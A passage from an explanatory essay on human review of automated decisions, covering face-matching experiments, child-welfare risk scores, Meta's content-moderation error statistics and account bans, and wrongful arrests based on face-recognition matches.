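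Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, asked people to compare photographs taken on average a year and a half apart. Half of the pairs showed two different people for some participants, but only one in ten did for others. According to Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people missed 25% of the mismatches when they were common and nearly 50% when they were rare. Medical Xpress (2014) reports the first figure as about 20%. People are more likely to overlook something they seldom come across, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

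Hasty responses alone do not explain the effect. Papesh and Goldinger let participants correct their first answers, made them state how certain they were of every decision, and offered them a second look at the faces, but the effect persisted in all three cases. Mueller and colleagues note that other researchers have also found it in professionals.

Who is harmed depends on which answer is rare, because reviewers can get used to giving the common one. At a border, almost everyone carries their own passport, so the officer gets used to answering "same person" and lets an impostor through. In the fraud queue, most alerts were false, so a reviewer may get used to dismissing them and dismiss real offenders too. When nearly all of a detector's alerts are correct, a reviewer may get used to upholding them and uphold the false ones too. Improving a detector can therefore make reviewers worse at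 catching its mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alerts are false. If reviewers upheld a quarter of the false alerts, there would be 25 wrongful actions, but if rarity raised that share to a half, as it did in the face experiment, there would be 50. The effect plausibly runs in the same direction for alerts as for faces, but nobody has shown that the figures carry over.

Mueller and colleagues tested how people match faces with an algorithm's help when mismatches are rare. Their test had 160 pairs of male faces whose ethnic mix followed London's census, and only 16 pairs showed different people. They used the real output of a current algorithm rather than inventing errors, and the algorithm was right on all 160 pairs. They told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Each participant judged every pair first without the algorithm's answer and then with it.

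The help improved accuracy, but none of the 110 participants in the two main experiments reached the 100% they would have scored by copying the answers they were shown. Half of the participants saw only "match" or "mismatch". After a long run of matches, they became more likely to answer "match" themselves and so missed more impostors. This bias was already strong in the first quarter of the test. The other half saw a similarity score between 0 and 1. They showed less of this bias, and they changed their minds less readily when the score was close to the cut-off of 0.5, where an algorithm is most likely to be wrong.

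This partly conflicts with Carragher and Hancock, who found no benefit from a similarity score. Mueller and colleagues point out that those participants could answer only "same" or "different", whereas theirs used a six-point scale that could record a change in confidence. Overall accuracy was the same with and without the score in both studies, so the score's advantage seems to be that it changes which errors people make. Mueller and colleagues' test contained only 16 mismatched pairs, and its algorithm made no mistakes, so it doesn't show whether people would catch a faulty algorithm's errors.

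### What a reviewer can add

In all these experiments, the reviewer had the same two pictures as the software and was usually worse at comparing them. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) describes people as currently the weaker link, because algorithms outperform most people, even those who have the algorithm's help. It still describes human involvement as necessary, because algorithms sometimes match faces of different sexes or races, which a person would notice at once.

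A person can also help by judging separately from the algorithm. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) cites earlier research in which a formula combined one facial examiner's ratings with an algorithm's independent ratings and achieved perfect accuracy. In most workplaces, though, a person sees the machine's answer before deciding. Asking for the person's opinion first may help, but participants in Mueller's experiments gave theirs first and still did worse than the algorithm.

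Reviewers may help more when they have evidence that the software did not use. De-Arteaga and colleagues had a rare chance to study this in a real workplace in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. From August 2016, software gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and a screener who wanted to close the case anyway needed a supervisor's approval.

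The county later discovered that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong values. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and looked at what the screeners had done. They excluded families already under investigation and reports that the law required the county to investigate.

Screeners sent 66% of all mandatorily flagged cases for investigation, but 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. Since the first figure includes the faulty flags, the rate for correct flags must have been somewhat above 66%. So screeners could tell correct flags from faulty ones to some extent, although none of them knew about the fault at the time.

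Screeners were better at spotting danger that the software had understated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Families who should have had a mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated however low their displayed score was. The approval rule may help explain why screeners made up for missing flags more fully than they resisted false ones. They needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a flag but not to order an extra investigation.

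The 57% confirmation rate for false flags isn't directly comparable to the 25% in Howard's experiment, because the two figures measure different things. A false flag meant that the score was wrong, but the child could still have been in danger. The caller might have described something alarming, and screeners investigated about 45% of reports overall. There is also some sign that their decisions were sound. After the software arrived, the share of investigations that led to services for the family or linked it to an open case rose from 37% to 44%.

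De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why these screeners did comparatively well. They had heard the call, and they had the access and time to read the family's records, which still held the correct values. They had learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so they knew what to look for without it. They also had the authority to disagree with the score, though this sometimes took a supervisor's signature. Because the study examined past decisions, it can't show which of these advantages mattered most, or whether new staff who have only ever worked with the score would do as well.

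The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because the correct information was available in another window. When a detector is wrong because the evidence itself is misleading, a reviewer needs a different source. Nadia's reviewer had only the picture, much like a face reviewer. A bank employee who can call a customer about a suspicious payment is more like the screener.

### Authority is not enough

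*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who had full authority to disagree. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

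A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The experimenters warned this last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their reluctance as algorithm aversion. But the discriminatory advice still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while with the generic AI, professionals as a group discriminated against women and Italians. People can reject much of a machine's advice and still adopt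 its bias, because they do not reject the biased parts in particular.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy unit, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias, which suggests that correcting the software did more than warning its users. Participants had only a few euros at stake and judged strangers on a screen, so the size of the effect could differ in real hiring.

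Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out. A lack of feedback might also explain why experience helped the passport officers so little, since an officer who lets an impostor through will rarely hear about it.

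### Time, quotas and blame

Reviewers need enough time to use the information and authority they have. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on the automated system when they were rushed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research from other fields that points the same way. Long shifts are also a problem, because people become less accurate at matching faces the longer they do it, according to Carragher and colleagues. The examiners who checked the long candidate lists were more accurate when they answered faster, but probably because easy cases take less time, not because hurrying helps.

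A quota limits how often a reviewer can look for evidence the detector didn't use. Suppose a reviewer must close 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift. Glancing at an alert takes 30 seconds, and checking the account history or contacting the owner takes another five minutes. Glancing at all 400 alerts takes 200 minutes, which leaves 280 minutes, enough for 56 checks. The reviewer has to decide the other 344 alerts on the same evidence as the detector. The staff who processed Robodebt notices worked under targets of this kind.

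Blame can distort decisions even when there is plenty of time. An employee will be tempted to put the consequences for themselves into the threshold formula instead of the harm to others. A moderator might be reprimanded whenever an account she cleared turns out to be fraudulent, but hear nothing about most of the innocent accounts she closes. If the first outcome is 20 times as bad for her as the second, she does best to uphold any alert with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being correct. The average alert in the fraud example had an 8.7% chance, so if she could not tell the alerts apart, she would uphold every one and wrongly close 9,990 accounts a month, even without any automation bias. If her employer punished only wrongful closures, making them 20 times as bad for her as wrongly clearing an account, she would need to be about 95% sure before closing one and would let most offenders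 go.

The face-matching experiments can't show how strong this effect is, because they generally gave participants a flat fee or course credit regardless of their answers. Mueller and colleagues suggest that border officers, who know what a missed impostor can lead to, might be less inclined to answer "match" than the volunteers in their experiments, and doubt that small cash prizes in a laboratory can reproduce that pressure. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people held accountable for their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability would protect innocent people only if it covered the false alerts reviewers upheld as well as the offenders they cleared. An employer finds out about a cleared offender when there is a new victim, but it often learns of an upheld false alert only if the person affected complains.

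## How do wrong removals on social media become lost accounts?

Meta estimates how often it removes the wrong posts without waiting for complaints. It samples posts already removed from Facebook and Instagram and has people judge each one again. Meta's *Precision* (2025), a page explaining the method, defines enforcement precision as the share of these posts that broke the rules. Because this measures removals rather than alerts, it reflects mistakes by both software and reviewers.

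Sometimes two people label the same item, and when they disagree, a third person decides. Because a sample gives only an estimate, Meta states a range. A precision of 98% to 99% would mean that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 removals were correct. The range accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for mistakes the labellers share with the original reviewers. If both misread a joke or a dialect in the same way, the labellers count a wrongful removal as correct, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

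Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) also describes how Meta estimates the number of posts it wrongly removes. For each type of violation, Meta multiplies the number of removals by the share that were wrong, then adds up the results. Separating the types matters because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. The precision figures in this table are invented.

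| Type of violation | Removals | Precision | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 300 million | 95% | 15 million |
| Violence and incitement | 8 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| Both | 308 million | 94% | 18.2 million |

Applying the overall 94% precision to the posts about violence would give an estimate of about half a million wrongful removals instead of 3.2 million. A platform could truthfully report 94% precision even if four in ten of its removals of a war reporter's posts were mistakes.

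### One removal in ten, one post in a thousand

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide precision figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of the hundreds of billions of items people had posted.

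Wrong removals can be counted as a share of all removals or as a share of all posts. Both figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions. Suppose people publish 200 billion posts in a quarter and the company removes 0.5% of them, or one billion. If one in ten removals is wrong, that makes 100 million mistakes, but only one for every 2,000 posts. The share of posts may reassure someone about to publish, but the share of removals is more relevant to someone whose post has just disappeared. Neither figure measures how many people were affected, since 100 million wrong removals could fall on 100 million users or repeatedly on a much smaller group.

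A quarterly average can also hide a brief spike in errors. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025, while the rate of mistakes otherwise stayed steady. If errors doubled for three days out of 92, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026. A rise from 90% to 91% reduces wrongful removals by a tenth if the company removes the same number of posts. If it removes more, mistakes can increase even as precision improves.

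### Did removing less leave more harmful posts online?

A platform can raise its precision by removing only the clearest violations. Meta moved in that direction in January 2025, when it announced steps to allow more speech, and it later credited "more targeted deployment of automated systems" with reducing mistakes. This approach may leave more harmful content up, which Meta tracks through prevalence, the share of content views that land on violating material.

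Meta reports that the prevalence of rule-breaking content has stayed much the same in most areas. In the third quarter of 2025, it rose for nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases largely to new training that changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

| Content | Prevalence before | Prevalence after | Meta's explanation |
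|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content, Facebook, late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Nudity, Instagram, late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Changed labelling of samples |
| Nudity, Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | New AI models closed gaps |
| Violent content, Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent content, Instagram, first half of 2026 | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

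Meta credits both decreases to its technology and none of the increases to its enforcement. Each explanation may be right, but outsiders can't check them. The figures rule out a very large increase in harmful material after the policy change, but not a moderate one, because the measurement method changed at the same time. A death threat seen by a few hundred people also barely changes an average over all views, however much it harms its target.

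### How strikes add up

Losing one post is a small harm to most people, but the removal puts the account at risk if it also adds a strike, a mark that counts towards a penalty. Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets out the usual steps on Facebook. The first strike brings a warning. At two to six strikes, the user temporarily loses particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike blocks the user from posting anything for a day, the eighth for three days and the ninth for a week. From the tenth on, each block lasts 30 days. A user who continues to break the rules eventually loses the account, though Meta's public list doesn't give the number of strikes at which this happens.

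Several rules limit how many strikes an account accumulates. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, strikes expire after a year, and most violations don't count if the post is more than 90 days old. If Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user each time, it may count them as one strike, which would help someone whose posts were removed because of a bug. A successful appeal also cancels the strike.

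A simplified example shows why the number of strikes matters. Let a platform punish anyone who gets three strikes in a year, and give each lawful post a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful strike. If errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes the next no more likely, the binomial formula gives the probability of any number of strikes:

> chance of exactly k wrongful strikes = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

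Here n is the number of posts, p is the chance that each post wrongly receives a strike, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of n. The chance of three or more strikes is 100% minus the chances of zero, one and two strikes.

| Lawful posts in a year | No wrongful strikes | One or two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | about 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 55.2% | about 8% |

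Someone who posts ten times as often runs several hundred times the risk, because the penalty applies only after three separate mistakes. This would mainly affect people who post often, such as small businesses and campaigners, and a platform-wide error rate would not show this.

Real thresholds differ from this example, and not every removal brings a strike. On Facebook, a user with three strikes loses some features, not the account. If it takes seven strikes to block someone from posting, the chance that a person with 1,000 lawful posts reaches the threshold falls from 8% to less than 0.01%. Meta raised its thresholds in 2023 and presented the change as a move towards more proportionate penalties in *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* (2023). Gizmodo reported that Monika Bickert, then the head of content policy, told users the company was acting partly because "we know we don't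 always get it right".

Allowing more strikes before removing an account protects people very well against random errors but much less against repeated ones. The Fuller Project, a news organisation that covers women's issues, reports that Instagram took down The Vulva Gallery, an illustrator's nine-year educational project whose drawings Britain's National Health Service had used. Creators who post about sexual health have accused several platforms of similar removals. If such an illustrator publishes 500 posts a year and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a wrongful strike, she will get five strikes a year on average and has about a 24% chance of getting seven or more. A warning lets a rule-breaker change their behaviour, but she has broken no rule and could avoid further strikes only by changing her subject.

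Instagram users have fewer steps between a warning and a ban. Meta told the Oversight Board, an independent panel Meta funds to review its decisions, that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking the rules. It mainly stops them from broadcasting live, which only users with more than 1,000 followers can do. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its June decision on an Instagram ban, the Board criticised this gap and proposed that Meta block offenders from posting for a set time. The Board also found that two of Meta's pages gave different thresholds for the 30-day restriction, five strikes and ten.

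### When one violation is enough

Meta can disable an account because of strikes or after a single violation that it considers "egregious", such as posting child sexual exploitation material or making a credible threat of violence. The Oversight Board calls the single-violation route "one and done". Its June decision, the first in which it reviewed the closure of an account, shows why a platform might want such a rule.

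The account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta did not review either promptly. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint went to an internal team, Meta removed a different post, which insulted her sexually. It found the threats and closed the account only after her second complaint. By then the owner had received ten temporary restrictions, seven of them lasting 30 days, but they only stopped him from broadcasting live. He was close to the number of strikes that would have closed his account automatically but had not reached it, so he would have kept the account for longer if Meta had relied on strikes alone.

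The Board agreed with the closure but not with how Meta generally makes such decisions. Reviewers weigh broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which different people could apply very differently. They also have no option between permanently banning an account and letting its strikes accumulate. The Board suggested a long but temporary suspension for cases with mitigating circumstances. This would also limit the damage when the accusation is false.

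When a single violation is enough to close an account, innocent users lose the protection of a rule that requires several strikes. Even if only one lawful post in a million led to a wrongful closure, a platform with a billion users who each published 100 posts a year would wrongly close 100,000 accounts a year. Those closures would hardly affect the platform's precision figure, which is based on pieces of content rather than accounts.

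### A father whom the police cleared

Human review doesn't necessarily prevent such a closure. Mark, the San Francisco father whose pictures of his son's infection Google reported as abuse in 2021, assumed that a person would clear up the mistake. He had worked as an engineer on a tool for taking down videos that users flagged, and he knew people often checked the software's decisions. But Google's reviewers confirmed the alert.

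The New York Times reporter who later saw the photographs called the decision to flag them understandable, because they showed a child's genitals in close-up. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions, but the reviewers saw no sign of one.

After confirming abuse material, Google searches the rest of the account, and EFF describes employees looking through all of Mark's family photos. Google also held a family video against him, which was six months old and showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could not remember the video and no longer had access to it, but he thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. Reviewers found the video only because of the first alert, and presumably judged it with the photographs in mind, so it was not independent corroboration.

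A police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach Mark because Google had shut down his phone number and email address. Mark learned that he had been under investigation when a letter arrived in December, ten months after the search. Google kept the account closed even then.

Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suggested to the newspaper that Google found it easier to refuse service than to decide which pictures of children are acceptable. Google would face an outcry if it reinstated an abuser, but it loses little by shutting out an innocent customer. In 2021 it disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child sexual abuse material. If 99.9% of those decisions were right, about 270 people wrongly lost their accounts, as Mark did. Nobody outside the company can check how many decisions were right, and few people would publicise such an accusation against themselves.

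### Bans for child exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Many of Meta's users have since described the same kind of accusation. By August 2025, more than 500 people had complained to the BBC about bans, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One of them, a former teacher in London whom the article calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May for alleged child sexual exploitation. He appealed, and the BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account and apologised in late July. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Ryan lost the account again, along with his Facebook account. The Facebook account was restored two days later. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook Groups that June but denied a wider problem.

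PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026) describes the case of Jack Rastorfer, a 19-year-old in Kansas who found most of his clients through Instagram. Meta accused him of sexualising children, rejected his appeal and permanently disabled his account. After a local television station reached an employee, Meta admitted the mistake and restored the account. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reports that two women in Maryland also regained their accounts after a broadcaster contacted Meta. In these cases, Meta changed its decision after someone outside the company drew attention to them, so it could have checked them better from the start.

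The software may sometimes correctly flag a post that the account's owner didn't write. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, Meta's precision measure would count its removal as correct, even though closing the accounts punished the hackers' victim.

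One mistaken closure can also lead to others. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found that Meta had blocked the Instagram accounts of his podcast and his equipment-lending project because they were linked to his personal Facebook account, which it had already closed. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that when Soza Martínez followed the link to appeal, he saw a message saying that Meta was checking his documents, although he had not sent any. Closing linked accounts makes sense against a real abuser. The man who threatened another journalist had several accounts, and had also targeted her from two of the others. But under the same rule, an innocent person can lose several accounts because of one mistake.

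These reports show that wrongful bans happen, but not how often. Journalists choose cases in which the user seems innocent, and some people who complain probably did break the rules. More than 65,000 people had signed a petition about account closures by June 2026, but even a low error rate could lead to many complaints, because Meta removes so many accounts. Meta said that it had automatically removed over 4 million suspicious accounts in 2025, according to the news agency ANI (2026) in *Meta Removes Child Abuse Ads After Government Notice*. If 1% of those removals were wrong, 40,000 people would have had good reason to complain. Ströbele Romero also reports accusations of censorship, because many of the known bans hit queer and progressive accounts. To test those accusations, researchers would need to know how often Meta wrongly closes comparable accounts of other kinds.

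### When AI replaces the reviewer

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years. The new systems are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that they replace some of the work of human moderators, including contractors from firms such as Accenture. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, such models already took over about half of all human review requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

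Meta says that the new models make 13% fewer mistakes than its human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in early tests, a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also reports that another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which a review team had caught. These gains are plausible because language models can take more context into account than older classifiers, and Meta says that its new models cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its previous systems covered about 80 languages.

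Whether users notice an improvement also depends on how many posts Meta checks with the models. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, so the share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to about 92%. But software is cheaper than people, so Meta might check more posts. If it checked twice as many and the AI removed posts at the same rates, it would wrongly remove 174 posts instead of 100.

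The tests could also overstate the gains. Meta compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and switches only when the AI consistently does better than its existing methods. This is a sensible safeguard, but if the reviewers' decisions are treated as the right answers, a model that repeats their mistakes would be scored as correct. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its models partly on past human decisions in appeals, so the models may well have learned such mistakes. Meta's employees also object that the models still block or hide harmless posts and that too few people supervise such a fast rollout.

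Replacing thousands of reviewers with a single model also weakens the protection that strikes offer. Reviewers may disagree about an ambiguous joke, so a comedian penalised by one reviewer may not be penalised by the next. A model that misclassifies the joke is likely to keep misclassifying similar ones. The comedian's wrongful strikes would then accumulate much faster than in the earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors, even if the model made fewer mistakes overall.

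The Oversight Board argues that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process handles the case again. Meta says that people still make the final decision when users appeal against a disabled account. Yet some of the roughly 750 members of the public who wrote to the Board said that Meta had refused their appeals within moments, which seems too fast for a person to have read the case. Meta did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals.

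In defence of Meta's new tools, a company spokesman told The New York Times that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about, Constantin reports. Those cases are therefore not evidence for or against the new models, but Meta could run the new models on the same accounts and publish the results.

A more convincing test would randomly assign some current cases to human reviewers and the rest to the AI. Other people would then judge a sample from both groups, seeing the context and hearing from the user but not knowing whether a human or the AI had made each decision. The test would need to measure precision separately for account closures and removals. The Oversight Board wants platforms at least to publish how many accounts they disable, with separate counts for strikes and for each "one and done" rule, and to let the public compare regions and languages. Appeal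 results, which EU law requires large platforms to publish, would add some information about the people who complain.

Checking the claim that the AI catches more violations requires a consistent measure of what it misses. Meta said in March 2026 that it would also start using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models both remove posts and measure prevalence, a threat they mistake for a joke will stay online and count as harmless in the statistics. To catch these errors, people would have to label part of the sample without seeing the model's answer.

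## Why do police arrest the wrong person when a face match is only meant to be a lead?

Police departments that use face recognition commonly tell officers that a match is only a lead, a reason to investigate someone and not proof of who committed the crime. Officers have still arrested people on little more than a match. In many of the known cases, they looked for further evidence but found only evidence that repeated the match, such as a witness who also thought the two faces looked alike. They overlooked or disbelieved evidence that could have cleared the suspect.

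### From a phone picture to an arrest warrant

Robert Dillon's case shows how this can happen. Most of the details come from his lawsuit, and no court has decided whether they are true. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, represents him.

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer viewed the security footage the next morning and photographed the screen with his phone instead of copying the video. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the pictures were low-resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

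The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures to nearby police agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition. The software turns each face into a digital code called a template, compares the codes, and returns a list of candidates, at most one of whom is the suspect. The sergeant passed on only Dillon's name, reporting "a 93% match on facial features." Dillon caught crabs for a living in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant didn't mention the other candidates or the poor quality of the pictures.

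O'Connell phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A colleague later showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, one of them Dillon's. She had been too busy that night to follow the encounter, but she knew the suspect as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. Two days later, an analyst reported that number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

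After six months without further investigation, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant. His application included the 93% match and the manager's choice but, according to the ACLU, left out the phone call, the number-plate search, the distance to Dillon's home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day, and a deputy arrested Dillon in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail and had to pledge his truck to raise bail. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* reports that prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the alleged offence.

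Everyone in this chain could assume that someone else had checked the match. The sergeant left that to O'Connell, O'Connell presented the match as an identification, and the judge knew only what O'Connell had written.

### What a 93% match means

A 93% match score measures how similar two face templates are, on a scale that the software's developers chose. Some products use a scale from zero to 1,000. The percentage is easy to misread as a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person, but calculating that chance would also require knowing how many strangers score as high.

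Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the Florida police database that produced Dillon's name contained more than 38.5 million pictures in 2022. Suppose only one stranger's picture in a million would score 93% or higher against the image from the restaurant. The search would still find about 38 such pictures. If the database also held one picture of the real suspect that scored equally high, each high-scoring picture would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of being his. If it held no picture of him, every match would be wrong, however high the score.

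Other evidence can change these odds. If one of the 38 lived near the restaurant, he would deserve a closer look than the rest. The manager had described a regular customer, and Dillon lived at the other end of the state, so police should have been less confident in the match.

### Why the witness agreed with the software

In a photo line-up, police mix the suspect's picture with pictures of "fillers", people they know to be innocent. A witness picking the suspect normally counts as evidence, because an innocent suspect should look no more like the offender than the fillers do, and the witness would have little reason to pick him over them.

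A face search undermines this reasoning because it finds lookalikes. The search selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the video, and police then chose five fillers who resembled Dillon. He was therefore likely to look the most like the man in the video, even if he was innocent. The ACLU argues that the manager's choice merely repeated the match rather than corroborating it.

A line-up loses much of its evidential value when software found the suspect because of his face, as an invented example shows. Suppose police hold 1,000 line-ups, the suspect is guilty in 100 of them, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspects through, say, anonymous tips, witnesses pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time, so 60 of the 105 suspects they pick are guilty (57%). If software found the suspects, witnesses pick an innocent suspect 40% of the time, so 60 of the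 420 suspects they pick are guilty (14%).

| | Suspects found through a tip | Suspects found by a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects whom witnesses pick | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Innocent suspects whom witnesses pick | 45 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Share of picked suspects who are guilty | 57% | 14% |

Before the line-up, each suspect has a 10% chance of being guilty. If the witness picks the suspect, that chance rises to 57% for a suspect found through a tip, but only to 14% for one found through a face search. The witness may be equally confident in both cases. An officer or judge who doesn't know about this difference will treat the two identifications as equally strong.

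In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU knew of by July 2026, police showed a line-up to a witness, who picked the wrong person. In others, an officer compared the pictures and concluded that the software's match was correct. Both checks rely on appearance, as the software does, and the face-matching experiments show how often people accept a false match. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the person's appearance, such as fingerprints, phone location or a payment record.

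### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face search tool. The tool returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Elizabethton, Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away.

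FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Dave Zibolski, then the city's police chief, later said detectives had "assumed wrongly" that the search also included security-camera pictures of the thief. The mistake mattered because a thief can put anybody's photograph on a fake card, so even a correct match would only have shown whose face was on the card, not who carried it into the bank.

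West Fargo police saw the same match but sought no charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Lipps's lawsuit, which Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* summarises. Fargo detective Lucas Heck did seek a warrant. Lipps alleges that he did not check her travel or financial records and ignored visible differences between her and the thief, including Lipps's neck tattoo. Fargo denies that Heck did no further investigation.

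US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. Her lawyer eventually produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the thefts. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge then agreed to drop the charges, and she left jail on 24 December.

The two dates are 163 days apart, a little over five months, though most reports say Lipps was in jail for six. She says she spent 108 of those days in Tennessee, which leaves about 55 for North Dakota, though some reports suggest she spent the whole period in a North Dakota jail. The face match may not explain all of the time in Tennessee. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* cites court records indicating that part of it also involved probation violations from earlier, unrelated matters. SocialMag's *Une grand-mère détenue six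 mois suite à une erreur de reconnaissance faciale* attributes all 108 days to alleged probation violations. Lipps says her jailers told her she was a fugitive and could not have bail. It is therefore unclear how long she would have been in custody without the match, although police arrested her because of the Fargo warrant.

A North Dakota judge set her bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. When she was released on Christmas Eve, she had four cents and no winter coat. She says she had lost her home, her car and her belongings by then.

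Zibolski acknowledged errors in March 2026. Fargo police said they would stop using information from West Fargo's system and would supervise the use of face matches more closely. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Zibolski apologised to the community but not to Lipps, citing the continuing investigation. One of Lipps's lawyers told Ratanpal that the authorities had never formally stated that she had nothing to do with the thefts.

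Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million on 15 September 2026. In their answer, the defendants deny breaking the law and say that investigators combined face recognition with other methods. They admit that Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city has asked the court to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which would stop Lipps from bringing the same claims again. The latest report, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (Electric 94.9, 2 December 2026), mentions no decision.

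### Evidence that police could have used

Police had or could have obtained evidence against the match in other cases too.

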